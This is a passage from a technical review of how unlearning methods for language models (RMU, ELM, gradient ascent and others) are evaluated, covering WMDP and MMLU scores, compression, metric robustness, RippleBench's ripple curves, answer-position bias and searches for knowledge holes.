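|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
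| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

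RMU looks excellent on the two main measures. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 32.5 points on WMDP biology and by only one point on MMLU. Three older methods did much worse on the same model. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, left WMDP biology at 43.8% and lowered MMLU to 51.2%.

After RMU, two of the three models scored at about the level of guessing on MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored lower on this harmless virology than on the hazardous biology that RMU was meant to remove. The total MMLU score barely reflects these losses. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a loss of 26.5 points in one of them would lower the total by less than half a point.

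Li and colleagues report this damage and call for more precise methods. CounterFact's near-neighbour questions would detect this kind of loss in an edited model, and later researchers have searched systematically for harmless questions that models no longer answer correctly after unlearning.

The same thing can happen with topics that are not hazardous. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove law from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the targeted law subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to retain, also fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics did much less damage to econometrics, where accuracy fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%.

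To look for incomplete removal, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and they took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide knowledge. This evidence is weak because a probe can't detect a fact that the later layers still store but can't retrieve from the garbled vectors reaching them. In another experiment, with an early version of the method, further training restored the model's cybersecurity score, so Li and colleagues say that RMU doesn't protect models whose weights are public.

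### ELM's three criteria

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader standard along with a method called ELM (erasure of language memory). The standard has three criteria for an unlearned model. Innocence means the model shows no trace of the removed knowledge, however it is tested. Seamlessness means it still writes fluently when a prompt touches the removed topic. Specificity means it performs as well as before on unrelated tasks.

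In knowledge editing, innocence corresponds to efficacy and generalisation combined, and specificity is called locality. Seamlessness resembles the fluency score in CounterFact. Together, WMDP and MMLU partly measure innocence and specificity, but they do not measure seamlessness.

RMU does poorly on seamlessness. When Li and colleagues tried to extract hazardous answers from Yi-34B after RMU, the model produced gibberish, which they count as a sign of robustness. It is a defect by ELM's standard, and it can affect harmless use. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) found that an RMU model's later answers can get substantially worse once forget-set content has come up in a conversation.

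ELM tries to avoid this by training the model to write about the removed topic as a non-expert would, with a separate training term for fluency. But its criteria don't cover harmless knowledge close to the target, such as ordinary virology, where RMU does the most damage. The innocence criterion doesn't require removing this knowledge, and the criterion protecting "unrelated" knowledge doesn't clearly apply to it. RippleBench later measured accuracy on such related topics for both RMU and ELM.

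### What a score near 25% can hide

Small open models now have about as much of this knowledge as the best models did in 2024. Qwen-3-8B correctly answered 80% of the WMDP biology questions that Sadhu and colleagues used, and GPT-4 scored 82% in the tests by Li and colleagues, though the set-ups differed.

Sadhu and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small model, and then compressed the resulting models. The methods included SimNPO, a version of negative preference optimisation without the comparison to the original model; LUNAR, which redirects activations towards those the model produces when it can't answer; and MANSU, their own method.

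| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP biology after 4-bit compression | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% | Not reported | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| LUNAR | 62.1% | 63.8% | 57.1% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Gradient ascent and SimNPO reached the ideal score on WMDP, but the models could barely answer MMLU questions either. The methods that kept MMLU accuracy above 55% all left WMDP accuracy at 43% or more. Corrected for guessing, a score of 43% means the model still knows about 24% of the answers, compared with 68% originally.

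MMLU can reveal that a model is broken, but not that it still has hazardous knowledge that its answers don't reveal. To test for such knowledge, Pan and Wang took the WMDP biology questions that a model had answered incorrectly, ruled out its first choice, and recorded how often its second choice was correct. Random guessing among the three remaining options would be correct a third of the time.

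| Model | First answer correct | Second answer correct, among questions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 66.9% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 25.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, negative preference optimisation | 24.9% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 26.9% | 36.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 32.1% | 34.9% |

After gradient ascent, a model that seemed to have lost the hazardous knowledge got two-thirds of its missed questions right on a second attempt. The original model got a smaller share of its own missed questions right, probably because it had missed mainly questions it couldn't answer, while the unlearned model had also missed many it could. Three of the 14 unlearned models that Pan and Wang tested had the same first score, 24.90% (317 of 1,273 questions), as one would expect if they had learned to pick the same letter every time.

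RMU held up far better, with second answers close to chance accuracy. It seems to block access to the knowledge more thoroughly than the other two methods, even if further training can restore it. Pan and Wang suspect that the result reflects rigid behaviour more than deeper removal. When they told the RMU version of Llama-3-8B that its answer was wrong, it changed that answer only 18% of the time, whereas the original model almost always did. But rigidity can't explain the figures in the table, because the first choice was no longer available in that test.

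### Forgetting that compression undoes

Developers often compress a model before release by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, so that it takes four bits to store. Unlearning usually makes small changes to billions of weights. Sadhu and colleagues found that the gap between adjacent levels is 47 to 828 times larger than the change existing methods make to a typical weight, and they argue that rounding erases these changes.

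Their data suggest that this is only partly true. If rounding erased the whole effect of gradient ascent, Llama's biology score would have returned to about 76%, but it rose only from 26% to 31%. A likely reason is that some weights start close to the boundary between two levels, so even a tiny change moves them to the next one. Over billions of weights, these jumps could preserve much of the intended effect.

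Across the three WMDP subjects and two models, compression changed the scores of existing methods by between −2.7 and +13.3 points. The largest rise was for SimNPO on Qwen-3-8B, where the cybersecurity score went from 27.0% to 40.3%, recovering half of what unlearning had removed. Sadhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that reported recovery of up to 83%. They did not test RMU. They describe it as leaving the weights unchanged, but it retrains three layers.

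MANSU changes only the layers that seem to produce the hazardous answers, then enlarges each small change until it reaches the next level. Compression lowered its WMDP scores in every subject on both models.

An unlearning method can also survive compression without removing the knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUARD-IT, which redirects the model's activations whenever a question resembles the forget set. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still there, yet on TOFU the method still worked after compression to four bits.

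### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested how trustworthy measures of forgetting are. They used TOFU's invented authors and a one-billion-parameter Llama model so they could control what each model had learned. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten and 30 without them, varying the wording and the training settings, and scored all 60 on 12 metrics.

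A metric's faithfulness is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. A useless metric would have a faithfulness of 0.5, and a perfect metric would have a faithfulness of 1.

To test each metric's robustness, Dorna and colleagues used about 400 unlearned models, leaving out those that had lost more than 20% of their utility or had failed to forget according to the metric being tested. A metric's robustness to compression is 1 if the knowledge it measures doesn't rise when the model is compressed, and lower the more it rises. To test robustness to relearning, they took an unlearned model and a model that had never seen the facts, and trained both on the forget set. If the unlearned model's score rises twice as fast as the other's, the metric gets 0.5, because it had missed knowledge the model still had. The overall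 score is a harmonic mean, so one low score reduces it sharply.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to compression | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap with the right answer (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

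Extraction strength performed best. It is the largest share of the right answer that the model can complete exactly when given the part before it. If the model needs the first 30% of the answer, its extraction strength is 0.7. Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the preceding tokens. The truth ratio compares the probability of a right answer with that of a similar wrong one.

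Multiple-choice accuracy, the standard score on WMDP, is not among the 12 metrics. The most similar one is probably the truth ratio, since both depend on whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. The truth ratio was the most faithful metric but among the weakest on relearning. If multiple-choice accuracy behaves similarly, it would be good at distinguishing a model that learned the facts from one that never did, but poor at detecting facts that an unlearned model could quickly regain. Nobody has shown that these results, which come from tests on facts about invented authors, carry over to hazardous knowledge.

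Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. RMU came second overall but had the lowest utility, 0.61 on a scale where the model before unlearning scores 1. They caution that the ranking changes considerably depending on how the scores are combined.

### Models that never learned it

The virology results are hard to judge because WMDP, unlike TOFU, lacks a reference model trained without the forget set. A model trained without the hazardous papers might also be worse at ordinary virology, in which case some of RMU's damage would be an unavoidable result of lacking the hazardous knowledge.

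Models pretrained on filtered data could supply the missing reference. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models had little of the targeted knowledge and no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They were also over ten times more resistant to relearning than models given existing post-training safeguards.

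A researcher could apply RMU to the unfiltered version of such a model and compare it with the filtered version on the same virology questions. If the filtered model scored 45% and the RMU model 26%, the 19-point difference would be collateral damage. If both scored 26%, RMU would have done no more damage than leaving the material out of training.

The comparison would depend on the filter, which may discard harmless virology along with the hazardous text or let some hazardous text through. It would also apply only to models that have a counterpart trained on filtered data, which Zephyr, Llama and Qwen lack. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt.

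## RippleBench and accuracy at increasing distance from the removed topic

WMDP tests the knowledge a model should lose, and most of MMLU covers subjects far from it. The ordinary virology that RMU damaged lies in between. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) covers this middle ground with about 353,000 questions on Wikipedia topics at varying distances from the topics of WMDP's biology questions. It measures how much accuracy a model loses at each distance after each of eight unlearning methods.

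They use "ripple effect" for any change that spreads beyond the target, not just for implied changes as Cohen and colleagues did.

### The ripple curve

Rinberg and colleagues start from the knowledge-delta, the performance that a model loses on one topic c:

$$
\Delta(c)=U(\theta,c)-U(\theta',c)
$$

θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the weights after the intervention. U can be any measure of performance, and RippleBench uses the share of questions about c that the model answers correctly.

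Semantic distance d(t, c) is a non-negative number that is small when topic c is close in meaning to the target t. It need not be symmetric. The ripple function averages the knowledge-delta over all topics at the same distance x:

$$
R(x)=\frac{1}{|K_x|}\sum_{c\in K_x}\Delta(c),\qquad K_x=\{c : d(t,c)=x\}
$$

Plotting R(x) against x gives the ripple curve. Here is a small one with invented accuracies for six topics:

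| Distance | Topic | Before | After | Knowledge-delta | R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80% | 50% | 30 | |
| 1 | B | 70% | 60% | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | C | 75% | 65% | 10 | |
| 50 | D | 75% | 71% | 4 | 7 |
| 500 | E | 70% | 62% | 8 | |
| 500 | F | 80% | 88% | −8 | 0 |

The curve falls from 20 points to 7 and then, at distance 500, to 0. The last figure is 0 because one topic lost eight points and the other gained eight. Locality, as editing researchers define it, would have counted both changes.

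Rinberg and colleagues say that accuracy should drop a lot near the removed topic and little far from it, but they don't specify an ideal curve. Even this general pattern is debatable for hazardous knowledge, since a harmless topic right next to a hazardous one should ideally lose no accuracy.

### From a WMDP question to its neighbours

The pipeline starts with the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, labels each question with the Wikipedia-style topic it mainly tests. Many questions share a topic, so this step produces 584 seed topics.

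A search system called WikiRAG then uses a separate, smaller model to turn every English Wikipedia article into an embedding, a vector that represents the article's meaning. For each seed, it retrieves as neighbours the 1,000 articles with the most similar embeddings. An article's rank in this list is its distance from the seed. Claude extracts five to ten facts from each article and uses them to write five four-option questions. The resulting dataset has 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics.

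The first ten neighbours of the seed "Influenza B virus" include "Influenza A virus". "Rhinovirus" appears between ranks 50 and 100, "Herd immunity" between 250 and 500, and "Lists of films" beyond 500.

The same rank can indicate different degrees of relatedness for different seeds. Wikipedia has so many articles about influenza that the one at rank 400 may still be closely related, whereas for the Hadza people of Tanzania even the article at rank 50 may be off topic. Ambiguous names can also make unrelated articles rank as close neighbours. The nearest neighbour of Agent Orange, a military herbicide, is an album called *Agent Orange*.

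Many articles are neighbours of several seeds, and Rinberg and colleagues count each one at every distance where it appears. Their data contain about 2.73 million question-distance pairs, so the average question counts at almost eight distances. This probably makes the curve too flat, because the unlearning methods target WMDP biology as a whole. An article at rank 3 for one seed and rank 600 for another is close to the removed material, but any damage to it also counts in full at distance 600. If eight ranks fell at random between 1 and 1,000, the smallest would be about 111 on average. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would avoid the problem. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option but chose the simpler average.

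### Results for eight unlearning methods

The unlearned models come from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods to Llama3-8B-Instruct, using 1,600 passages from WMDP's biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 passages of Wikipedia text as the retain set. Their table gives the version of each model with the best balance between forgetting and general ability:

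| Method | What training does | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 70% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss on forget text and lowers it on retain text | 25% | 52% | 0.13 |
| TAR | Prepares the model to resist later retraining | 28% | 54% | 0.12 |
| RMU | Pushes activations for forget text in a random direction | 26% | 59% | 0.68 |
| RMU+LAT | Does the same while an adversary disturbs the activations | 32% | 60% | 0.71 |
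| RepNoise | Makes activations for forget text resemble random noise | 29% | 59% | 0.71 |
| ELM | Makes the model write like a non-expert | 24% | 59% | 0.76 |
| RR | Turns activations for forget text at right angles to the originals | 26% | 61% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | Projects out the activation directions that matter most for forget text | 31% | 63% | 0.78 |

MT-Bench grades long written answers, here on a scale that starts at 0.1. Gradient difference and TAR left models that could barely write fluently.

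On RippleBench, the original model's accuracy stayed high at every distance from the removed topic. All eight unlearning methods reduced accuracy markedly at distance 1. Gradient difference and TAR left it more than 25% below the original model's, while RMU+LAT, RR and PB&J had more moderate effects. Accuracy generally recovered with distance, most smoothly for ELM, but some loss remained beyond distance 50. At the largest distances, RR and PB&J came close to the original model's accuracy.

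RippleBench accuracy on topics far from the removed one adds little information beyond MMLU scores. Gradient difference and TAR lose the most accuracy on these distant topics and have the lowest MMLU scores, while RR and PB&J lose little and have the highest. Accuracy on topics close to the removed one is more informative, because MMLU has few questions about them.

The accuracy curves of all eight methods also rise and fall at the same distances. Rinberg and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which happen to be harder at some distances than at others. The methods differ mainly in how far their curves lie below the original model's.

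Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints of each model during unlearning, so Rinberg and colleagues could also track the ripple effect over time. Accuracy fell steadily under RMU, while under ELM and gradient difference it fell early and then partly recovered. The trends looked similar at distances 1, 50 and 500, and the methods that removed the most knowledge near the target also did the most damage far from it. Stopping RMU earlier would therefore reduce collateral damage, but it would also remove less of the target knowledge.

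Rinberg and colleagues repeated the ELM test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. The four ELM curves were nearly identical, which they take as a sign that the curve depends on the unlearning method more than on the model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so the four models represent at most three families, and the researchers repeated the RMU test only on Zephyr-7B.

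### What human workers checked

Rinberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check four steps of the pipeline. Few such workers know specialist biology, so they saw only questions that Claude had rated as easy, along with a parallel set on school subjects such as photosynthesis and the Second World War. The results for the biology questions were:

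| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Say which of two topics is closer to a seed topic | 61.7% |
| Answer a question with the extracted facts in view | 75.8% |
| Answer a question without the facts | 47.6% |
| Match an article to its topic, out of four | 85.2% |
| Match a WMDP question to its seed topic, out of four | 95.8% |

The first result depends heavily on which ranks are compared. Workers were right 85 to 97% of the time when one topic was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, but they did no better than chance when both were far away. The ranks therefore separate near topics from distant ones, but the difference between rank 300 and rank 600 may mean very little.

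Workers' accuracy was 28 points higher when they saw the facts from which Claude wrote the questions, so the questions do depend on those facts. But even with the facts, workers got about a quarter of the questions wrong. Some of those errors may come from careless workers and some from faulty questions. Nobody rated whether the questions were hazardous.

### Whether answer position matters

The right answer in RippleBench is A for 10.2% of questions, B for 37.6%, C for 44.1% and D for 8.1%. This imbalance is probably because a language model wrote the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models rarely put the right answer at D, and this held for nearly all the tasks and models it tested.

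The imbalance among correct answer letters can affect the ripple curve, although Rinberg and colleagues argue that it doesn't because the original and unlearned models answer the same questions. A model that always answers C scores 44.1% and one that always answers A scores 10.2%, even though neither uses any knowledge to answer. If the original model scores 70%, the measured loss would be 25.9 points for an unlearned model that always answers C and 59.8 points for one that always answers A.

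The imbalance matters even if the model's guessing habit stays the same. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest correctly with probability g has an accuracy of k + (1 − k)g. When k falls from k₀ to k₁, the measured loss is (k₀ − k₁)(1 − g), so it depends on g:

| Guessing habit | g | Measured loss when k falls from 60% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads guesses evenly | 25.0% | 15.0 points |
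| Always guesses C | 44.1% | 11.2 points |
| Always guesses A | 10.2% | 18.0 points |

A change in how a model guesses can also change its accuracy, even if its knowledge stays the same. If k stays at 60% but the model switches from guessing evenly among the options to always guessing A, its accuracy falls from 70.0% to 64.1%. If it switches to always guessing C, its accuracy rises to 77.6%.

These are extreme cases, but Pan and Wang found identical WMDP scores for three unlearned models, which suggests that some models behave this way. *SCOPE* (2025) found that Llama models tend to favour the first option, so a damaged Llama model that picks it by default would lose more accuracy on RippleBench than its loss of knowledge alone would cause.

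Scoring the text of each answer option instead of its letter might reduce the effect of a model's preference for one letter. But *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) showed that the two scoring methods can lead to different conclusions about the same unlearned model.

Varying the order of the options is a simpler remedy and needs no new questions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on legal multiple-choice questions, putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn and averaging the scores. A model that always picks the same letter then gets exactly 25%.

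### The bomb-next-door gap

The unlearned models score between 24% and 32% on WMDP biology, but much higher on RippleBench questions at distance 1. Rinberg and colleagues call this difference the "bomb-next-door" gap. They conclude that the methods suppress the WMDP examples but leave the underlying concepts largely intact. They also attribute the gap partly to words with several meanings, which can place unrelated articles next to a seed. The gap is much smaller when they plot accuracy against embedding similarity instead of rank.

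A knowledge-editing researcher could read the same gap as good locality. RippleBench's questions come from Wikipedia articles, and most of the information in those articles about a family of viruses is harmless. A model that loses hazardous knowledge but keeps these harmless facts passes a locality test.

The gap may have little to do with distance, and this needs checking before choosing between the two readings. An earlier version of *RippleBench* reported a large gap at distance 0, where the questions are about the seed topics themselves. Experts wrote the WMDP questions, many of them from research papers, while Claude wrote the RippleBench questions from Wikipedia, and the two sets probably also differ in difficulty, even on the same topic.

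Che and colleagues' training data differ in the same way. Their forget set consists of research papers and their retain set of Wikipedia text, so training directly protected the kind of text that the RippleBench questions come from. A gap would be likely even if the methods did not distinguish hazardous from harmless biology.

Rinberg and colleagues argue that their human study rules out an artefact of how they built the benchmark, because question quality did not decline with distance. But the study compared RippleBench questions only with one another, not with WMDP questions, and the gap is between the two benchmarks. The position of the correct answers could also contribute to the gap. A model that always answers C would score about 25% on a test whose correct answers are spread evenly across four positions, but 44.1% on RippleBench.

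### Evidence that could separate the two readings

Narrow removal and good locality make different predictions only about hazardous questions:

| New questions on the removed topics | If removal is narrow | If locality is good |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls |
| Harmless | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high |

RippleBench doesn't label its questions as hazardous or harmless, and probably very few are hazardous, so it can't distinguish the loss of hazardous knowledge from the loss of harmless knowledge. WMDP would benefit from such labels too. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled WMDP cybersecurity questions not to be dangerous. If a model that originally scored 58% kept that accuracy on those 20 questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score about 30%. Pushing its score down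 to 25%, the level expected from guessing, would mean removing harmless knowledge.

The available evidence on hazardous questions counts against the most literal form of narrow removal. Che and colleagues did not train on the WMDP questions, so their models had to generalise from papers to questions. Li and colleagues found that RMU lowered accuracy on their 122 unpublished biology questions about as much as on the public ones. Che and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.64 between their models' WMDP biology scores and their scores on a separate test of dual-use biology from the UK government's AI Security Institute. This is weaker evidence, since a badly damaged model would do poorly on both tests.

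Good locality fares no better on harmless questions. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, extended WMDP with safe questions that resemble the hazardous ones in technical depth and wording. They identified 25 categories in the WMDP biology questions and had GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, write four safe questions for each. These are some of their results before and after unlearning, in per cent:

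| Model and method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU school and college biology | Safe neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 65.9 → 31.7 | 58.7 → 57.6 | 72.0 → 69.2 | 98 → 47 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 65.9 → 26.6 | 58.7 → 52.8 | 72.0 → 46.3 | 98 → 28 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 69.1 → 25.0 | 60.1 → 40.2 | 74.7 → 37.9 | 100 → 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 69.1 → 33.2 | 60.1 → 53.9 | 74.7 → 66.3 | 100 → 48 |

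RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by about one point on MMLU and three on MMLU's biology questions, but by 51 points on safe questions about neighbouring topics. Corrected for guessing, the model lost 70% of what it knew on the safe questions and 84% on the hazardous ones. Neither reading predicts this result. The removal was broad enough to affect questions the model had never seen, but it also removed a great deal of harmless knowledge.

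Sampling error is a minor weakness of this result, since a score of 47% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points and the drop was 51 points. A bigger one is that no expert checked the biology questions, although a human expert did validate the cybersecurity set, where RMU lowered Zephyr's score from 96% to 46%. Zephyr also answered 98% of the safe biology questions correctly before unlearning, so they must be much easier than WMDP's, or the answers can be guessed from the options. The unlearned models also differ from those in RippleBench. The RMU version of Llama lost 20 points on MMLU here but only five in the tests by Che and colleagues. Such large differences between models and training runs also make it doubtful that a ripple curve depends mainly on the unlearning method.

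Results from RippleBench and from the safe questions of Diamant and colleagues seem to conflict on how much neighbouring knowledge survives, but the two may test different kinds of neighbour. Diamant and colleagues imitated the wording of WMDP, while RippleBench follows Wikipedia, and unlearning may affect text according to how it is written as well as what it is about. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) supports this, finding that text with the same sentence structure as the forget data was more similar to that data, in gradients and activations, than text on the same topic.

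A decisive experiment would vary hazard and writing style independently. For each seed topic, experts would write hazardous and harmless questions, some in the style of research papers and some in the style of an encyclopaedia, chosen so that the original model is equally accurate on all four kinds. If unlearning is precise, accuracy will fall on the hazardous questions in both styles. If it mainly affects a style of writing, accuracy will fall on the research-style questions, whether hazardous or not. The experts would have to keep the hazardous questions private, as Li and colleagues did.

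A model pretrained on filtered data would again be a useful reference for the harmless questions. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) counts a loss as collateral damage only if retraining without the forget data would have avoided it.

### Embedding distance and logical relation

In RippleEdits, two facts are near if a few Wikidata links connect them, whereas in RippleBench, two topics are near if their Wikipedia articles have similar embeddings. Rinberg and colleagues point out that flu vaccines and COVID vaccines are close in meaning but have no formal relation.

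The two measures can disagree. Suppose a model should forget that Prince was born in Minneapolis. The fact that the Mississippi runs through the city is logically close, because a multi-hop question can combine the two facts. Yet the article on the Mississippi would probably rank far below articles on Prince's albums, which have no bearing on where he was born. A ripple curve could therefore miss a related fact that helps recover the deleted one, while RippleEdits would miss damage to topics with no Wikidata link to the target.

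Similarity between internal representations in the unlearned model is the best-supported predictor of collateral damage. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that retain-set examples whose internal representations were closer to the forget set showed larger losses after unlearning. *GONE* (2026) found the same pattern for facts from a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts like Wikidata. Editing research also supports this. Baser and colleagues found that activation similarity predicted unintended changes well in their tests, while Wang, Gu and colleagues found no consistent relation between damage and distance in Wikidata.

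RippleBench measures distance with the embeddings of a separate search model, which may not match how Llama3 represents the same topics. The ripple function allows any distance measure, so a researcher could re-sort the existing questions by activation similarity in Llama3 and compare the two accuracy curves. If the new curve were steeper, activation similarity would be the better predictor of which topics lose accuracy. The researcher would still have to judge question by question which losses are collateral damage, because neither kind of similarity indicates whether a fact is hazardous.

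## Knowledge holes and the search for harmless questions that unlearning breaks

RippleBench samples topics at set distances from the removed one, so it detects damage only in what its questions cover. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) instead search for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They call each of these questions a knowledge hole.

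### Four conditions and two searches

A question has to meet four conditions to count as a knowledge hole:

- It is a valid, well-formed question.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The last condition treats everything in the forget set's documents as intended removal, whether or not it is hazardous. The research papers in the WMDP biology forget set contain many harmless facts. If they explain what COVID-19 is, for example, a question about that can't count as a knowledge hole. When the goal is to remove only hazardous knowledge, losing that answer is collateral damage, so the method probably understates collateral damage.

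Ko and colleagues search in two ways. One is to write "adjacent" questions from keywords in the forget set. For their test of RMU, they took 200 samples from the WMDP biology papers and had a language model write five questions about terms in each. They told the model to ask about safe general knowledge, preferably using terms on the border between general biology and expert virology. One example was "What is systemic lupus erythematosus (SLE)?" GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then discarded invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set. Only 105 of the 1,000 questions remained, probably because the papers contain so much ordinary biology.

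For "latent" questions, which can be about anything, they used reinforcement learning to train Llama-2-7B to write questions that the unlearned model answers badly. It started from the adjacent questions and from questions about Wikipedia text. A judge model assessed each new question together with the unlearned model's answer. The reward was 0 for an invalid question and 10 for a valid question with a gibberish answer. For other valid questions, worse answers gave higher rewards. There was also a bonus for questions that differed from earlier ones in wording and meaning, and a penalty if the question-writing model drifted far from its original behaviour.

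Ko and colleagues kept only the questions with the maximum score of 10, which left 1,627 for RMU. They filtered these for validity and overlap with the forget set, leaving 359, and then removed similar questions, leaving 75.

### What they found for RMU

They tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released. GPT-4o mini graded the answers to both sets of questions from 1 to 10. A score of 1 usually means the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

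| Test | Before | After | Answers graded 1 after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent questions (105) | 7.85 | 4.50 | 45.7% |
| Latent questions (75) | 7.75 | 1.04 | 98.7% |
| MT-Bench | 7.26 | 6.96 | |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% | |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 81.3% | 81.2% | |

One of the latent questions asks how virology relates to other sciences, such as molecular biology and medicine. The unlearned model responded with a string of disconnected words.

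The latent questions for RMU stayed close to the removed topic. Nearly all the categories that a language model identified among them concern viruses, vaccines or related research. Ko and colleagues also tested three methods based on gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation, which they used to remove answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances. For those methods, the search found failures on cooking, folklore and entertainment. This suggests that RMU's damage is more local, but the evidence is weak because, once questions near virology earn full reward, the reward does little to push the search towards more distant topics.

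### Why 98.7% is not a failure rate

The latent questions are in the test because the unlearned model failed them. Suppose a model fails one harmless question in a thousand. Someone who tries 100,000 questions and keeps the failures will have about 100 questions, and the model will fail all of them. The failure rate on the kept questions would also be 100% if the model failed one harmless question in ten.

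In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that as long as a model makes any mistakes, someone can look for them and build a test on which it scores zero. The model's absolute score on such a test therefore does not measure its ability.

Ko and colleagues' own data illustrate the problem. They saved several checkpoints while unlearning 50 harmful samples with LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers, and ran a new search on each:

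| Training step | Harmful answers | Adjacent questions | Latent questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Not reported | 7.26 | 5.88 | 6.70 |
| 400 | 54% | 7.16 | 1.71 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.01 | 1.27 | 6.32 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.45 | 1.13 | 5.08 |

At step 400 the model had lost almost nothing on the adjacent questions, but its latent score was already close to the minimum, so the score barely distinguishes a nearly intact model from a badly damaged one.

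The latent failure rate can't be used to rank unlearning methods either, because each method faced questions that the search had tailored to it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that such test sets disproportionately lower the scores of the model used to build them. RMU's latent failure rate, the highest of the four methods, therefore doesn't show that RMU does the most damage. In their introduction, Ko and colleagues also pair RMU's 98.7% with an adjacent failure rate of 75.2% that belongs to a different method.

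The latent result shows that knowledge holes exist. The original model answered these 75 questions well, and the unlearned model failed 74 of them. The failures also seem repeatable, because the final grading was separate from the judging that set the reward. After one of the repairs described below, only 15% of the newly found questions received a final grade of 1.

A control would make the search more informative. Researchers could run the search with the same effort against the original model and count how many questions earn the full reward. They could also test each unlearned model on the questions found for the other unlearned models.

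RippleEdits also selects questions by a model's behaviour, but only its behaviour before the edit. This filter removes questions the model already couldn't answer, but it doesn't predetermine how many of the remaining questions the model will fail after the edit.

### What the adjacent questions support

Of the 105 answers to adjacent questions, 48 (45.7%) got the lowest grade. This is a real failure rate because nobody consulted the unlearned model when writing or filtering the questions. It applies only to safe questions that ask about terms from hazardous-biology papers but aren't answered in those papers. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 36% to 55%, and the true uncertainty is larger because several questions can come from the same paper.

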